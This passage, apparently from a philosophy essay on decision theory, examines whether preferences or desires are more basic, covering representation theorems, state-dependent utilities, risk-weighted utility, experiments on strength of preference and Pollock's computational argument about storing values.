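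The *stipulative* version avoids the evidence by defining a person's utilities as the numbers the theorem assigns to her. People who violate the axioms have no utilities in this sense, though they still have desires. The *explicative* version adds that the new notion is a good replacement for the everyday notion of desire. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought such a replacement should be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. Meacham and Weisberg accept that the new notion is simple and precise. But if it applies to hardly anyone, it is not similar enough to the original, and we cannot use it to explain or criticise what people do.

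Meacham and Weisberg admit they cannot examine every possible version. The empirical half of their dilemma also depends on how well expected utility theory predicts choices, and they note that some researchers defend the theory. Still, a preference-first theorist who appeals to Savage's theorem needs one of these premises or a better one. Meacham and Weisberg treat preferences as dispositions to behave, but argue that nearly the same objections apply if preferences are mental states.

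None of this shows that desires are more basic, because psychologists might find that the brain stores only comparisons. Meacham and Weisberg recommend treating credences and utilities as theoretical notions that come from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and leaving psychologists to find out what they are.

### From rational preferences to rational beliefs

The normative claim has a similar gap. Suppose people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. By the theorem, anyone whose preferences do satisfy them can be represented as having probabilistic credences and maximising expected utility. It does not follow that anyone ought to have such credences or maximise expected utility. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If all his preferences match those of a possible puritan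 who maximises expected utility, they satisfy every axiom even though he acts against his own desires.

To close the gap, the argument needs a premise that Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call Representation Accuracy. The premise is that if a unique probability function and utility function reproduce an agent's preferences by expected utility, then those functions describe her actual credences and utilities. ("Unique" allows for a change of scale in the utilities.) Given this premise, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms really has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility. So if we ought to satisfy the axioms, we ought to have such credences and maximise expected utility. But Representation Accuracy is close to the counterfactual version, since it is about what an agent's mind would be like if her preferences satisfied the axioms. Like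 that version, it therefore either lacks evidence or is true by definition.

Without the premise, one could conclude only that people ought to choose *as if* they had probabilistic credences and maximised expected utility. This just requires their preferences to satisfy the axioms, which is one of the argument's starting assumptions.

Christensen proposes a different repair. He turns Savage's definition of comparative belief into a norm called Informed Preference. Under this norm, someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a bet that wins a desirable prize if B happens over one that wins the same prize if A happens. Nora can then violate the norm by being more confident of rain than of snow but still preferring to bet on snow. Christensen argues that if her preferences satisfy the axioms, only one probability function fits them in the way the norm requires, so her credences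 ought to match that function.

Meacham and Weisberg object that this function is unique only among *probability* functions. If p is Nora's credence in an event, we could replace it with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

where f(p) is infinite when p is 1. Some values are as follows.

| p | f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | infinite |

The new numbers break all the probability axioms. An impossible event gets −1, but probabilities are never negative. A certain event gets infinity instead of 1. Heads and tails are incompatible, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of "heads or tails", but each gets 0 while "heads or tails" gets infinity. Yet f keeps all events in their original order, and Informed Preference is only about order. Someone whose degrees of belief were the numbers in the right-hand column could therefore have exactly Nora's preferences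 and satisfy the norm.

### Different scales or different minds?

Meacham and Weisberg's objection builds on Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), which points out that the preferences in these theorems also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In Zynda's example, we multiply each credence by 9 and add 1, so that credences run from 1 to 10. We then change the decision rule to match, multiplying the utility of each outcome by one less than the new credence in the event that brings it about, and adding up the results.

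Nora was indifferent between tea for certain, with a utility of 0.7, and a bet that gives her coffee (utility 1) if a stranger's train is late and water (utility 0) if it is on time. On Zynda's scale, her credence of 0.7 that the train is late becomes 7.3, her credence of 0.3 that it is on time becomes 3.7, and certainty becomes 10. Zynda's rule subtracts 1 from each credence before multiplying it by the utility, so the bet scores 6.3 × 1 + 2.7 × 0 = 6.3 and the tea scores 9 × 0.7 = 6.3. Every act scores nine times its old expected utility, so her other preferences also stay the same. But the new credences are not probabilities, even on a scale where certainty is 10, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11.

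If both descriptions fit, it is unclear why we should say that Nora's credences are the probabilities. Hájek raises this objection to arguments from representation theorems. Zynda responds that the descriptions are different notations for one state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. He concludes that degree of belief becomes a "purely ordinal notion". On this view, it is a real fact about Nora that she thinks the train is more likely to be late than on time, but not that she thinks it more than twice as likely.

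Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. We could no longer say that Nora is much more confident of one thing than of another, or that she is more confident of rain than her brother is. But the size of a difference in confidence seems to matter. People need no time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 being 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that their credences are far apart in the first choice and close together in the second.

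Zynda could still defend a norm about order, for example that if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". Informed Preference and the axioms would support this norm. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the norm is already more plausible than some of the axioms used to argue for it.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contains a better response to Zynda's example. We normally measure length so that the lengths of joined rods add up. We could instead write 10 for one metre, 100 for two metres and 1,000 for three. We would then multiply the numbers for joined rods, so a one-metre rod joined to a two-metre rod would measure 10 × 100 = 1,000. Only the ordinary scale represents joining by addition, but it doesn't follow that addition has no physical meaning on that scale. Similarly, we can change the notation for credence without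 reducing it to a bare ordering, so long as we change the decision rule to match.

This also answers Hájek's point that probabilism, the view that rational credences are probabilities, is standardly defined by the probability axioms, which Zynda's function breaks. The reply in the draft is that credences are states of a person, not numbers, so a probability function and some other function can both describe them accurately. If so, Zynda's function doesn't threaten probabilism. But Christensen's argument still has a gap, because two people can have the same ordering but different credences on the same scale. Someone who was 25 percent confident of heads and 25 percent confident of tails on the ordinary scale could be indifferent between betting on heads and on tails, just like someone who was 50 percent confident of each.

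Other descriptions do attribute a different state of mind. Suppose Nora is indifferent between two bets. One gives her coffee if it rains and water if it stays dry, and the other gives her water if it rains and coffee if it stays dry. On the usual description, her credence in rain is 1/2, and coffee has a utility of 1 whatever the weather. On another, her credence in rain is 1/4, and the weather affects how much she cares what she drinks, so coffee has a utility of 2 in the rain and 2/3 when it is dry. Water has a utility of 0 on both descriptions. On the second description, the bet on rain has an expected utility of 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, and the bet on dry weather has an expected utility of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. If we adjust the utilities of other drinks in the same proportions, the two descriptions assign the same expected utility to every act whose outcome depends on the weather.

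Savage's axioms do not rule out this second description. They require Nora to prefer coffee to water in all weathers, which she does on both descriptions, but they do not settle whether coffee is *equally* good in all weathers. According to the draft, two descriptions are equivalent only if we can translate their credences and their utilities separately, value by value. Here we can't, because a utility of 1 on the first description becomes 2 or 2/3 on the second, depending on the weather. So the descriptions differ about what Nora believes and how much she wants coffee on a wet day, though her preferences among acts are the same on both. If one of them is right, something besides those preferences makes it right, perhaps how surprised she is when it rains or how much the thought of coffee appeals to her when it does.

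### Is there anything for a representation to miss?

An interpretivist holds that an agent has only the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation ascribes to her, so on this view the best interpretation of Nora cannot be wrong about what she desires. Interpretivism is the most direct reply to the bank machine example, but how much it helps the preference-first view depends on what an interpretation has to fit.

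If an interpretation only has to fit preferences among acts, the two descriptions of Nora in the rain are equally good. An interpretivist would have to say either that there is no fact about which is correct, or that some further principle favours the simpler one. On Lewis's version, an interpretation also has to fit the agent's evidence, upbringing and physical make-up. The machine then doesn't count as a teller, because it does almost nothing else that tellers do. We could also say that Holmes wants Irene to be in danger if that best explains the rest of his mental life. But Lewis's version avoids the objections by giving up the claim that preferences alone settle what someone desires.

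Other philosophers have tried to prove theorems that apply to real people. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, modifies Ramsey's approach to cover agents who break the laws of probability, for example by being less than certain of a logical truth, or more confident of a claim than of something that follows from it. The axioms apply to only part of an agent's preferences, so the agents need to maximise expected utility only when choosing among a limited class of gambles. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, also relaxes the assumptions about rationality, so that theorists can ascribe credences to partly irrational people.

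These theorems answer the complaint that hardly anyone satisfies the axioms, but the credences and utilities they assign to an agent who satisfies weaker axioms could still differ from her actual beliefs and desires. Elliott himself doubts that any existing theorem lets us derive all of a person's credences and utilities from her preferences. He adds that defining credences by their effects on preference leaves out how they depend on perception and reasoning.

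Elliott offers a different argument that preferences are more basic than utilities. If someone assigns a higher utility to tea than to water, she must prefer tea. But someone could prefer coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, and no assignment of utilities fits that pattern. So it seems that a person can have preferences without utilities, but not the reverse. Elliott takes this as some initial support for the view that preferences are more basic, but does not claim that it is conclusive.

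A desire-first theorist can explain the same asymmetry by taking the looser view, on which people infer their preferences from their desires and sometimes make mistakes. Nora's cycle would then show that one of her preferences misrepresents her desires, not that she has no desires. How much she wants each drink might also depend on what she is comparing it to, and Elliott himself mentions that utilities might depend on context. His argument is stronger against the stricter view, which rules out cyclic preferences unless the strengths of the desires change between comparisons.

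### Taking the beliefs out of preferences

Even if the numbers do describe the agent's mind, the preference-first theorist faces another problem, because preferences among acts depend partly on beliefs. The theorist could avoid this dependence on beliefs by starting from Nora's preferences among outcomes she is certain to get, but those preferences would give only an order, without strengths.

Nora's ranking of the drinks does not determine how strongly she wants each one, even when combined with her beliefs. She and her brother Tom both rank coffee above tea and tea above water, and they agree about the chances in every lottery. But Nora finds tea exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of coffee with water otherwise, while Tom finds it exactly as good as a 40 percent chance, so they make different choices. If both choose on the basis of what they want and believe, there must be a conative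 difference between them that the ranking of drinks leaves out.

A preference-first theorist could say that this difference lies in their preferences among lotteries. The theorist could argue that these preferences are conative after all, because Nora can rank "a 70 percent chance of coffee" against tea whether or not she thinks anyone is offering her that chance, just as her attitude to fresh coffee did not depend on her beliefs about the café's pot. This reply is reasonable for lotteries with stated chances, but not for Savage's acts, where the agent has to supply the probabilities herself. It also implies that the preference for a chance of coffee is as basic as the preference for coffee, which is hard to believe, since Nora seems to care about the chance only because she cares about the drink.

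Alternatively, the theorist could add comparisons between steps. Nora might care more about getting tea instead of water than about getting coffee instead of tea, while Tom might care more about the second step. With enough drinks, such comparisons could determine the relative sizes of all the steps without any gambles. They fit the preference-first view well because they are comparative and need not involve beliefs about chances. But von Neumann and Morgenstern and Savage did not start from preferences of this kind, so a theorist who relies on them needs independent evidence that people have them. A desire-first theorist will also say that Nora can compare the steps only because she wants each drink to some degree.

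The desire-first theorist can't assume that Nora wants tea more strongly than Tom does, relative to coffee and water. Tom may want tea just as much but be less bothered by the risk of getting water.

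## Do the derived utilities measure strength of desire?

If Tom wants tea as much as Nora does but minds the risk of getting water less, the utilities we derive from their gambles make him seem to want tea less than she does. Expected utility theory gives tea a utility of 0.7 for her and 0.4 for him, but the difference comes from their attitudes to risk. Derived utilities can also misrepresent how much a person wants something when that depends on facts she is uncertain about, such as the weather or her health. In either case, we might predict many of a person's choices correctly and still be wrong about how strongly she wants things.

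### Desires that vary with the state of the world

As we saw, Nora's bets on the weather fit two descriptions of her, one of which makes her utilities depend on the weather. Many other pairs of descriptions are equivalent in the same way. Suppose her credences are 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in sun, and each drink has some utility x for her in either weather. If we change the credences to 0.2 and 0.8, and the utilities to 2.5x in the rain and 0.625x in the sun, every act keeps its expected utility, because 0.2 × 2.5x and 0.8 × 0.625x both equal the original 0.5x.

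On the new description, Nora thinks rain is unlikely but cares four times as much about what she drinks when it rains as when it doesn't. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general method. We can pick any new credences that leave every state possible and multiply the utilities in each state by the old credence divided by the new one. Here the multipliers are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rain and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for no rain.

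Savage's theorem yields a single probability function because it is restricted to utility functions on which each consequence is equally good in every state. His axioms guarantee that such a utility function fits Nora's preferences, but we need a further assumption to conclude that it is the correct one.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected that Savage's probabilities are unique only relative to a choice of which prizes count as constant. In a simplified version of their two-currency example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen next month. Nora is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar at the lower rate and a bet that pays a dollar at the higher rate. If a dollar is equally valuable to her at both rates, her credence in each rate is 1/2. But the bets also pay the equivalent of 100 yen and 150 yen. If a yen is equally valuable to her at both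 rates, her credences in the lower and higher rates must be 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. A dollar and a yen can't both keep a constant value when the exchange rate changes, and Savage's axioms don't determine which one does. Knowing whether Nora plans to spend the money in Boston or in Kyoto would help, but her preferences among these bets don't reveal what she wants the money for.

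### Working out the belief from a different bet

The economist Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage in a letter, and Savage replied that it was serious but that he would "live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas develops a version of Aumann's example in which Guillain–Barré syndrome has paralysed a man, who may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must consider recovery nine times as likely as continued paralysis, so her credence in recovery is 0.9. But she may value money much more if he recovers and they can spend it together. She could then be very pessimistic about his recovery and still be indifferent about the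 policy.

Tsakas proposes to find her credence by asking about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a clinical trial that gives him a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug rather than a placebo, and the wife doesn't know which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. We can therefore use ordinary bets to measure how confident she is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't.

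Suppose these credences are 0.8 and 0.4. She knows that the overall chance of the drug is 0.5, so her credence r that he recovers during the trial must satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which makes r equal to 0.25. Her credence that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since the chance of the placebo is 0.5, her credence that he recovers if he gets the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. She thinks a placebo makes no difference to his chances, so 0.1 was also her credence in his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial. Assuming that her utilities were state-independent, we had put it at 0.9.

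We can use the insurance policy to work out how her desire for money varies. For her, a 0.1 chance that he recovers and she loses $10,000 balances a 0.9 chance that he doesn't and she gains $90,000. This is possible only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't.

The method replaces one assumption with several others that are easier to believe. The wife must have no stake in the drug once she knows the outcome, must consider the placebo ineffective, and must accept the stated chance of 50 percent. Her choices can't confirm all of these assumptions, though they might show that one is false. She must also think the drug affects his chances, since otherwise the two conditional credences would be equal and we could learn nothing about recovery from them. If there is no trial, Tsakas suggests using other proxies, such as whether the doctor who predicted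 the recovery is an expert or a charlatan. Earlier methods asked people to make hypothetical choices, or relied on people's power to influence which state comes about.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, also claims that the method gives meaning to the statement that the wife prefers her husband to recover. This is doubtful, because the figure of 81 compares the value of a dollar in the two states, and a person can have more use for money in a state she dreads, as a homeowner might after a fire. If we added 1,000 to the utility of everything that could happen after a recovery, the expected utility of every act would rise by the same amount and the wife would make the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices how much she wants him to recover.

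Some theorists deny that this is a problem. In their view, state-independence is a convenient way of dividing preferences into probabilities and utilities, and every way of dividing them predicts the same choices among acts. Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor may ask what a property expert thinks will happen to house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, whether the wife books a holiday for two next summer may depend on whether her credence in recovery is 0.1 or 0.9. The reply also applies to desires, because a person who cares much more about her drink on wet days will probably be more disappointed to find the café closed on a wet day than on a dry one.

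### Weak desire or dislike of risk?

Even when the chances are known and a thing is equally good in every state, someone's choices between it and gambles can misrepresent how much she wants it. Suppose an agent's desire for B is halfway in strength between her desires for C and A, but she will give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A is at least about 71 percent. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, expected utility theory assigns B a utility of about 0.71, because B's utility equals the chance of A at which she is indifferent between B and the gamble. If utilities measured how strongly she wants things, B's utility would be 0.5.

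Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a theory that can assign B the value 0.5. Expected utility theory can describe the value of a gamble as the utility of its worst outcome plus the possible gain above that, multiplied by the chance of the gain. Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces the chance p with a weight r(p), so a gamble that gives A with chance p and C otherwise is worth

u(C) + r(p) × (u(A) − u(C)).

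If our agent's weight is r(p) = p², a 71 percent chance of A counts for 0.71², or about 0.5, which is why she finds the gamble as good as B. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed describes the risk function as a third parameter alongside probability and utility. Other agents can have other risk functions. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives the square root of p as an example for a risk-seeking agent, for whom a 25 percent chance counts for half. If r(p) = p, the theory is the same as expected utility theory.

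Buchak describes two people who both take $50 over a coin toss for $100, but for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to represent both as caring less about the second $50, which is true only of Alice. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) discuss the reverse mistake in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, using a story by Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler refuses to swap his copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he dislikes risk. The gambler replies that he takes risks for a living, and that spare copies of a book are almost worthless to him.

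A defender of expected utility could reply that people can't tell how much they value things without thinking about gambles. But the gambler can know why he refused without knowing exactly how much he values each copy. A defender could also reply that utilities only summarise choices, so it doesn't matter which reason someone had for choosing. Stefánsson and Bradley object that we often want to say that someone chose an option because of its expected utility. They add that a theorist who recommends a choice based on a person's utilities must assume that she had them before she chose.

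### What further choices can show

The replies are weaker because the two reasons don't always lead to the same choices. Let A be $5 million, B $1 million and C nothing. Suppose Eve and Ruth would each give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were at least 71 percent. Eve maximises expected utility and assigns B a utility of 0.71. Ruth assigns B a utility of 0.5 and squares the chances. Each faces the two choices that Allais made famous, in Buchak's version. The first is between a 10 percent chance of $5 million and an 11 percent chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. The second is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

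| Option | Value for Eve | Value for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| $1 million for certain | 0.710 | 0.500 |

The third value for Ruth is the sum of two terms. The gamble gives her a 99 percent chance of at least $1 million, which contributes 0.99² × 0.5, and a 10 percent chance of raising that to $5 million, which contributes another 0.1² × 0.5. Both women choose the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the first problem. In the second, Eve gambles and Ruth takes the certain million.

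No utility function could make Eve choose as Ruth does. If u is the utility of $1 million, the first choice requires 0.1 > 0.11u, so u must be less than 10/11. The second requires u > 0.89u + 0.1, so u must be greater than 10/11. Many real people prefer certainty, as Ruth does. Collins's *anomalies in expected utility theory* reports that 82 percent of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's participants chose $2,400 for certain in the version with smaller prizes.

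Small bets also show that caution can't be only a matter of how much people value money. Buchak cites a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin about an expected utility maximiser who never values an extra dollar more as she gets richer. If she turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she is, she must also turn down a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. This is because she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth only if the value of an extra dollar fell by at least an eleventh with every $210 she gained. At that rate, even infinitely many further dollars have a limited total value. Since hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining a fortune, people who refuse the small bet must have a reason besides the declining value of extra money.

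Still, the Allais choices do not prove that Ruth's utility for $1 million is 0.5. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists two ways to keep expected utility theory: call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail. For example, Ruth might find it worse to end up with nothing after turning down a certain million than after losing a long shot. If we count these as different outcomes, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, and her utility for $1 million need not be 0.5.

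Stefánsson and Bradley think that Buchak separates attitudes to risk too sharply from desires. They extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about chances, so that an agent can assign a desirability to a 50 percent chance of A as well as to A. That chance need not be half as desirable as A. For Ruth it might have a desirability of 0.25, although she wants B to degree 0.5. On this account, her caution is itself a desire about how chances are distributed. If they are right, it was too quick to assume that Nora cares about a chance of coffee only because she cares about the coffee.

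A preference-first theorist can accept any of these accounts. Buchak argues that suitable axioms on preference let us define the utility function even for people who care about risk, so a theorist can construct both u and r out of preferences. But the preferences don't determine whether to use Buchak's theory, Stefánsson and Bradley's, or a finer description of the outcomes, and these can give different answers about how much Ruth wants $1 million.

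### Comparing one difference with another

The example assumed that Ruth wants B exactly halfway between C and A. One way to find this out is to ask her to compare the step from C to B with the step from B to A. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt showed how to build a utility scale from such comparisons. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, give the example of judging that one's preference for $10 over $0 is stronger than one's preference for $110 over $100. If someone makes enough judgements like this, and they fit together, there is a function u on which

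the preference for A over B is at least as strong as the preference for C over D exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

The function is unique up to scale and an added constant, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from lotteries, but the judgements need not involve chances. To fit together, the judgements must form an ordering, and steps must add up. For example, if the step from water to tea is as large as that from milk to juice, and the step from tea to coffee is as large as that from juice to wine, then the step from water to coffee must be as large as that from milk to wine. There must also be enough options to divide large steps into small equal ones.

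This method lets us separate Nora's and Tom's tastes from their boldness. If both judge that the step from water to tea equals the step from tea to coffee, tea has a utility of 0.5 for each of them. Nora's demand for a 70 percent chance of coffee then shows caution, and Tom's willingness to accept 40 percent shows that he likes to gamble. If instead Nora thinks the step from water to tea is the larger one and Tom thinks it is the smaller, their tastes differ.

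Economists call these comparisons judgements of strength of preference. A preference-first theorist can take the name literally and say that preferences come in degrees, that people can tell which of two preferences is stronger, and that the utility scale records their answers. On the desire-first view, Nora desires each drink with a certain strength and is comparing the differences in strength.

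The desire-first view has a small advantage in that it explains why steps must add up. If Nora wants coffee, tea and water to degrees a, b and c, the gap between coffee and water must equal the sum of the other two gaps, because a − c = (a − b) + (b − c). If the strengths of her preferences are basic facts instead, she could prefer coffee to tea by 1, tea to water by 1, and coffee to water by 5. The preference-first theorist has to add a norm or a fact about the mind to rule this out, as with transitivity. The advantage would disappear if people's judgements often failed to add up.

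However, a scale built from difference judgements, like one built from lotteries, has no natural zero, so it doesn't measure how much Nora wants any single drink. A desire-first theorist needs other evidence to measure the desires themselves.

### Experiments on introspection and gambles

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about steps agree with the utilities derived from their choices between gambles. They recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan and excluded three who did not seem to understand the instructions. The other 47 each answered questions at a computer, with an experimenter present, about sums in French francs (about six to the dollar).

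The gambling questions used a method that works even if people weight chances unevenly. A student compared two gambles. One gave 5,000 francs with a chance of 1/3 and 2,000 otherwise, and the other gave a larger sum t with a chance of 1/3 and 1,000 otherwise. The software adjusted t until she was indifferent. If w is the weight she gives to a chance of 1/3, her indifference means that

w × (u(t) − u(5,000)) = (1 − w) × (u(2,000) − u(1,000)).

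The researchers then replaced the 5,000 francs with t and looked for a still larger sum that made her indifferent again. The right-hand side of the equation is the same in each of the six rounds, so the six steps between successive sums are equal in utility, whatever w is.

For the introspective questions, the students compared sums directly instead of choosing between gambles. They looked for a sum whose advantage over t was as great as t's advantage over 5,000 francs, then found the next sum in the same way, and so on. The table gives the averages.

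| Utility | From gambles (francs) | From direct judgements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first step is the same in both columns because the direct judgements started from it. None of the later differences between the columns was statistically significant. The steps get longer in both columns, which means an extra franc mattered less to the students as the sums grew.

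The students may have answered both sets of questions with the same rule of thumb, so the researchers asked the last 34 students a different kind of question, namely which certain sum they found as good as a gamble between 5,000 francs and the top sum on their own scale. When the chance of the top sum was 1/3, the answers agreed with the other two methods. When that chance was 2/3, the average answer was 13,329 francs. Expected utility theory would assign this sum a utility of 2/3, but it falls below the halfway point on both scales in the table.

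Prospect theory, according to which people weight chances unevenly, can explain the mismatch. Other studies had found that people on average treat a chance of 1/3 as about 1/3 but a chance of 2/3 as only about 0.51. When Abdellaoui and colleagues used these weights, the four sets of utilities no longer differed significantly. Like Ruth, the average student therefore gave too little weight to a fairly high chance, but their exact weights differed, because Ruth squares chances and so would treat 1/3 as 1/9.

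This is fairly good evidence that uncorrected gambles mismeasure how much people value money, and weaker evidence that corrected gambles measure it accurately. The direct judgements gave higher sums at every later step, and the last was an eighth higher, so a larger study might find a real difference. The five gaps are not independent, though, because each sum builds on the one before. The choices were also hypothetical, because the sums were too large to pay out. The weights for the chances were averages from other people, and the researchers found no significant results when they analysed students one by one, so the experiment tells us little about whether any particular student's utilities matched her judgements.

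Other results support this. In 1999, Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder compared judgements of strength with utilities derived from gambles over time spent with migraine. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the two agreed once the utilities were corrected using prospect theory. *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) compared five ways of deriving utilities from gambles and found clear violations of expected utility theory. If different gambles give the same person different utilities for the same outcome, those utilities can't all measure how strongly she wants it.

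Abdellaoui and colleagues offer a psychological explanation of why people's choices among gambles agree with their direct judgements. A student who weighs a chance of getting t instead of 5,000 francs against a chance of getting 2,000 instead of 1,000 has to sense how much better t is than 5,000, which is also what she judges when asked directly. On this explanation, choices among gambles depend on a sense of how much better one outcome is than another. That makes it less plausible that the measured strengths are merely patterns in those choices, but they could still be either degrees of preference or strengths of separate desires.

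### Ascribing utility functions to people

Whether an economist needs to correct a person's derived utilities depends on what the utilities are for. An insurer who wants to predict which policies the paralysed man's wife will buy can assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, because every description of her beliefs and desires that fits her choices among policies predicts the same purchases. An economist who wants to know how optimistic she is, or how much she would value money after a recovery, can't assume this. Nor can anyone who surveys homeowners about house prices or party members about the next election, because the people surveyed care about the outcome.

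Corrections for risk matter most when economists measure utilities with gambles and then apply them where there is no gamble, as health economists often do. Suppose A is full health, B is a partial recovery and C is a severe illness, and that all the patients at a clinic share Ruth's attitudes. The clinic can with certainty bring either 100 patients from C to B or 60 from C to A. If B's utility, measured with gambles, is 0.71, the partial recoveries add up to 71 and the full recoveries to 60, so the clinic should choose the partial recoveries. But the strength of these patients' desire for B is only halfway between that of their desires for C and A. Measured by strength of desire, the partial recoveries add up to 50, so the clinic should choose the full recoveries.

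If one of these patients already has B and is considering an operation that would lead to either A or C, her doctor should not correct for her caution. She would want the operation only if its chance of success were at least 71 percent, but a doctor who considered only how strongly she wants each outcome would recommend it at 51 percent.

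## Do computing costs and human choices favour desires or preferences?

To choose between treatments, the clinic needs to know how much better its patients find one state of health than another. This could be either a difference in strength between two desires or a basic preference that comes in degrees. Schulz argues that neither decision theory nor the amount of computing involved can tell us which view is right, but that some patterns in people's choices are easier to explain if preferences are basic.

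### Expected preferences

Expected utility theory seems to need desires, since it assigns a number to each outcome separately. Schulz shows that we can rewrite it in terms of comparisons. He uses the term "primary preference" for a graded preference between outcomes, and we can measure it by the difference between two utilities:

d(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

To compare two acts f and g, we take the primary preference between their outcomes in each state, multiply it by the probability of the state, and add up the results:

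P(s₁) × d(f(s₁), g(s₁)) + P(s₂) × d(f(s₂), g(s₂)) + … = EU(f) − EU(g).

The sum is positive exactly when f has the higher expected utility, so expected primary preference ranks acts just as expected utility does. Suppose Nora can have tea for certain or toss a coin that gives her coffee on heads and water on tails. Her utilities are 1 for coffee, 0.7 for tea and 0 for water. The toss is better than the tea by 0.3 on heads and worse by 0.7 on tails. Her expected primary preference for the toss is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.2, so she should take the tea. The expected utilities, 0.5 for the toss and 0.7 for the tea, differ by the same amount.

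This definition starts from utilities, but we can also start from preferences. If Nora's primary preferences are basic, we can give water the value 0 and give every other drink a value equal to the strength of her preference for it over water. These values reproduce all her primary preferences, provided that the steps add up, as they must for Alt's scale. In that case, the mathematics doesn't settle whether the steps or the values are basic. If the steps don't add up, no utilities fit them, and a desire-first theorist has to explain why.

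### What an agent can store

An agent also has to store her desires or preferences. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock accepts that Ramsey and Savage showed how an orderly preference ranking determines a numerical measure of value. But he argues that neither people nor artificial agents could store their values as a ranking and work out the numbers from it, because the ranking would be too long.

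Suppose Nora cares about four features of a morning drink: whether it is hot, wakes her up, is quick to make and is cheap. If the features combine freely, there are 16 kinds of drink and 120 pairs to compare. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the value of a drink, she needs to store only four numbers. With twenty features, there are over a million kinds of drink and about 550 billion pairs, but she needs to store only twenty numbers.

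| Features | Possible outcomes | Pairs of outcomes | Stored values, if values add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 20 |

If her preferences are transitive, she can store one sorted list instead of every pair, but with twenty features the list still has more than a million entries. Pollock lets the agent shorten the list by leaving out anything that makes no difference to value, but finds that it is still too long. By his count, an agent with 150 features to care about would need a list of at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The agent could store about 300 numbers instead. In *Thinking about Acting*, he concludes that it is "computationally impossible" for the values agents use in decisions to be based on preferences.

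The saving in storage depends on additivity, the assumption that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Pollock treats additivity as a default that an agent can override by storing an exception. For example, someone who likes vanilla ice cream may enjoy it much less straight after a dill pickle, so she stores a separate value for that combination. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, so she could store an exception for every pair. But if every larger combination also needed its own value, she would again need a million entries.

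This shortcut doesn't work with a plain ranking. If Nora ranks heat above speed and speed above cheapness, we still don't know whether she would rather have a drink that is only hot or one that is both quick and cheap.

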